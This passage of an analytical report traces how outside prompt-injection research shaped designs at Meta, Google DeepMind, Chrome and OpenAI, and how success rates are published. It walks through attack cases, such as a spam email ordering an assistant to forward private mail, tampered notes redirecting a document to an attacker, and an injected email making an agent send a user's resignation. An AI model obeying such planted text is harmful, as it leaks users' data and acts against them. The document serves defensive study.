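The disputes over ChatGPT, Copilot and the coding tools were mostly about repairs, public notices and money, not bans or lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection have also suspended the accounts of people doing research in the public interest. Longpre's team withholds the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell whether any of them were testing prompt injection.

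## Outside research in the companies' own designs and documents

A company that restricts outside testing can still use what outsiders learn, and it sometimes names the source of an idea in its design documents. An explicit credit is the best evidence of influence, because a company gains little by crediting outsiders for its own work. A design that addresses a published finding without crediting it is weaker evidence. Timing alone is the weakest evidence, especially for 2025 and 2026, when researchers published so many findings that almost any change came soon after one of them.

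### The lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two

Willison described the lethal trifecta in June 2025, and on 31 October Meta published a rule for people who build agents. In Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the company names two inspirations: Willison's trifecta and a similarly named policy from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The rule concerns three properties:

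- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. Meta's B and C are broader than Willison's versions, which cover only private data and ways to send it out. The rule therefore also applies to an agent that a hostile web page could cause to delete files or make a payment.

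Suppose a spam email tells an assistant to collect its owner's private messages and forward them. The developer can prevent this in any of three ways. They can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, so it never sees the spam. They can run it in a test environment that contains no real mail. Or they can let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after the owner has approved the draft.

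Meta also allows an agent to change capabilities during a session. A research agent might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. Even if a web page has hijacked the agent by then, it can no longer send anything out. Restoring the connection later in the same session would make data theft possible again.

Meta says the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risk, which is a narrower claim than saying it prevents injection. Meta also lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the harms the rule doesn't address. Ariel Fogel, who contributes to the security project OWASP, said that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

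The rule's main drawback is that it limits agents' autonomy. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for some highly sought-after uses, such as an agent that works in the background, because stopping for approval would be disruptive. Users may also approve a dangerous action without reading it.

Meta explicitly credited Willison within five months of his post, and he clearly influenced what it recommends to developers. His effect on Meta's own products is unknown, because its examples are hypothetical and it doesn't say which of its products follow the rule.

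### Separating a trusted model from an untrusted one

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had earlier proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. For a request to summarise the latest email, the process is as follows:

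1. The privileged model asks for the email, and the controller stores it under the label VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, and the controller gives the text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model sees only the labels. A hostile email can corrupt the summary, but its text can't reach the model that sends mail. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model could also write something that tricks the user into pasting private data into a website.

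In 2025 Google DeepMind published a design called CaMeL in the paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The DeepMind team named Willison in the paper, called his proposal a "significant step forward" and then described a flaw in it. Willison (2025) quotes these passages in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

In the team's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model then carries out its original plan with that address and sends the document to the attacker, although it never saw the hostile text.

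CaMeL deals with this by keeping track of where data came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs to extract something, such as an address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. An address taken from the notes is as untrusted as the notes.
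4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might send email freely to known addresses and ask the user about any other.

If CaMeL's interpreter and policies are correct, hostile text can't add a step to the program or send data somewhere the policies forbid. Ordinary code does the checking, so persuasive wording doesn't help the attacker. But CaMeL can't ensure that a summary is true.

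The extra security makes CaMeL less convenient. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and users who are asked for approval too often may start agreeing to everything. CaMeL also handles instructions such as "do whatever this email asks" poorly, because the model that plans the steps never reads the email. The DeepMind team said that prompt injection was still not solved.

Willison had an obvious interest in pointing out the connection, but the quoted passages support him. The DeepMind researchers named an outsider's idea and built on it. They also contributed a good deal themselves, including finding the hole, which he hadn't noticed. The method of tracking data comes from older security engineering.

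### What Chrome kept of the idea

Google then used part of this work in its browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) described a component called the User Alignment Critic as "inspired partially by the dual-LLM pattern" and by CaMeL.

The agent's main model reads web pages and proposes actions, such as clicking a button. A separate model, the critic, sees only a description of each action and decides whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic vetoes an action, the main model tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

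Chrome's design differs considerably from Willison's, in which the model that uses tools never reads untrusted text. Chrome's main model does read it and can therefore be hijacked. This makes the agent more useful, because it can react to what it finds on a page, but gives up the guarantee that came from keeping untrusted text away from that model. The critic is also a language model and might approve a harmful action that looks relevant to the task.

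Google also designed stricter limits on which sites the agent may read and on which sites it may click or type. The first version tracked only one list, of sites where the agent could do both. Parker wrote that Google needed to see how people used the agent before adjusting the limits further.

Google tells business customers that CaMeL partly inspired the critic, but does not mention Willison's pattern there. An outsider's contribution can go uncredited once a company's own laboratory has developed it further. A missing credit elsewhere is therefore only weak evidence that outsiders had no influence.

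Outside researchers and company staff also sometimes write papers together. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 authors from organisations including ETH Zurich, IBM, Google and Microsoft. They recommended designs that prevent an agent from performing arbitrary tasks.

### Similar designs without a credit

Between September 2025 and January 2026, four companies described much the same restriction to stop agents from visiting web addresses they had made up. Anthropic included it in the documentation for Claude's web-fetching tool, which Willison quoted that September. Meta suggested it for a travel assistant in the Rule of Two. Google limited addresses generated by Chrome's model to known public ones, and OpenAI published a similar rule for ChatGPT in January.

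The restriction blocks the leak that Samoilenko and Rehberger demonstrated in 2023. In his April 2023 post on the two models, Willison also recommended tight control of outgoing links and pictures. Google and OpenAI credit no outsider for the rule in their posts. The remedy is fairly easy to think of once engineers know about the leak, so the outsiders' demonstrations probably mattered more than their advice.

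A case at Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, is easier to trace. Sasi Levi and the firm Noma Security found that the browser would load pictures for Salesforce's AI agent from a trusted domain whose registration had expired. They registered the domain and used it to receive data about sales leads. According to Willison, Salesforce corrected its list of trusted sites and then went well beyond the reported domain, adding a mechanism to stop the agent from producing links to any untrusted domain.

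OpenAI's March 2026 post on agent design is a more ambiguous case. In it, OpenAI explains that an attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the system) and a "sink" (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context). This resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but OpenAI presents it as traditional security engineering and could have reached the idea without him. The post also reproduces an attack by outside researchers that worked half the time in testing. That success rate would have been just high enough to qualify for the safety bounty OpenAI opened two weeks later.

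### OpenAI's admission and its restricted mode

Three years after Willison had said he knew no reliable defence against prompt injection, mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (November 2025) complained that AI companies had still been suggesting a few months earlier that it could be fixed. It added that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were still suggesting this. The complaint is hard to check because it names no particular statement.

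On 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on Atlas, OpenAI's browser, soon after its October launch. Fortune (2025) describes how a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's agent. These demonstrations would have made a more confident statement difficult to defend, but OpenAI's post does not connect them to the admission.

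In February 2026 OpenAI gave some customers a way to act on that warning. Its announcement, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), describes an optional mode that restricts ChatGPT's outgoing connections. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also limits or turns off pictures in answers, file downloads, connections to other services, and the features that let ChatGPT research or act on the web.

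Lockdown Mode is meant to remove a hijacked model's ways of sending data out, which Willison had said was generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. It doesn't prevent injection. Administrators can still allow particular apps and actions, so the protection depends partly on their choices. Check Point also found a way around Lockdown Mode, as described earlier.

In 2023, Samoilenko suggested that ChatGPT stop displaying Markdown images altogether. Lockdown Mode comes close to this, but only for people who turn it on and accept its other restrictions. OpenAI offered the mode first to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June. The company considers it unnecessary for most users.

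Other users see "Elevated Risk" labels on some network-connected features. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks, especially prompt injection. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it thinks the defences are good enough. The labels leave some of the decision to users, who usually know less than OpenAI about how likely an attack is.

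### Published success rates

Companies have also begun to publish how often prompt injections succeed against their products. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and, in a later comparison, those for Meta. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results that Anthropic published for Opus 5 in July 2026.

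| System | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test with very strong attacks | 1; 10; 100 | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% |
| Opus 4.5 in a browser | Anthropic's adaptive attacker | 100 per environment | 8.0% for the model alone; 1.4% with new safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 writing code | restricted environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen | extended thinking, no safeguards | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% |
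| Opus 4.6 operating a screen | extended thinking, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Meta's LlamaFirewall | 97 tasks from the public AgentDojo benchmark | not given | 17.6% without it; 1.75% with it |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 in a browser | 129 scenarios | not given | 0% |

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a November system card for newer Anthropic models. A system card is the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, and this one again has a section on prompt injection.

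Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% for ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99% for 100. The measured rates were lower, evidently because some targets resisted repeated attacks while others gave way early. A single-attempt rate is therefore not a reliable basis for estimating how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

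The rates also measure different things. Anthropic's 1.4% is the share of all attacks the model encountered that succeeded, while a rate after 100 attempts counts a target as beaten if any one of them succeeded. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% compares two models on the same test, so it is good evidence of progress. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Opus 4.5's 63% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

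Opus 5's record of no failures in 129 browser scenarios is impressive, but the sample is small. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks Opus 5 will meet, its true failure rate could still be about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Anthropic wrote of the earlier browser results that even a 1% attack success rate was a "meaningful risk". Real attackers will also look for scenarios outside the sample.

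Those earlier results also show how much the safeguards around a model matter. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut Opus 4.5's rate by more than four fifths, while its original safeguards had lowered it only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

Other companies have published less. Resilient Cyber (2026), a newsletter for security professionals, noted in February that Google claimed more resistance to injection in its card for Gemini 3 but gave no success rates. OpenAI didn't separate the rates in its GPT-5.2 card by type of product. By August, OpenAI had added injection results to the card for GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Few attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, but more did when they arrived through tools and outside content, which matters more to most users because a stranger would attack that way.

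### Pressure from inside and from customers

Companies' internal testing also contributed to these changes. OpenAI says attacks found by its own automated system prompted the December update to Atlas. The company had trained a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it when they worked. The model could test a draft in a simulator, read the target agent's private reasoning and then improve the attack. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an email written by the attacking model made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

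OpenAI says some of the strategies had not appeared in outside reports. Outsiders can't verify that, but it is plausible because they can't read the agent's private reasoning or run as many trials. OpenAI used the attacks to train a new version of the agent. Outside research may have helped persuade the company to build such a system, but it doesn't explain this update.

Google also tests Chrome's agent automatically, starting with attacks written by security researchers and using language models to produce variations. Parker doesn't say whether those researchers work for Google. If some are outsiders, Google's internal testing also uses outside findings.

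Customers had their own reasons to want these changes. Resilient Cyber urged its readers to ask why a vendor would withhold its success rates, and in June VentureBeat compared the safety information four AI companies had published, to help security teams choose a model. OpenAI published its figures for GPT-5.6 within about two months. Business demand explains that timing at least as well as any researcher's report. It also helps explain why OpenAI gave Lockdown Mode to organisations first.

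OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security chiefs to assume that anything an agent reads may be hostile, and to limit what the agent can do. In one example, text in a code repository tells an agent to install unapproved software. OpenAI calls instructions to the model a weak defence and recommends rules that block the installation. Guan had given similar advice about agents' tools and keys, but OpenAI supports its principles with documents from Google, OWASP and the US standards agency NIST, and limiting a program's powers is a much older idea than prompt injection. OWASP's contributors include outside researchers such as Fogel, so some of their findings may have reached OpenAI without their names.

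Outside research best explains CaMeL's division between two models, Chrome's critic and Meta's Rule of Two, because their makers say where the ideas came from. Of these, Chrome's critic matters most to users because it is part of a widely used product. The link is next strongest for the limits on web addresses, which block an attack that outsiders demonstrated first. Microsoft had credited Rehberger for reporting the same leak. Outsiders supplied many of the attacks that Lockdown Mode guards against, but business customers probably had more to do with OpenAI's decision to offer it. The link is weakest for the Atlas update and the published success rates, which the companies' own testing and their customers' questions are enough to explain.
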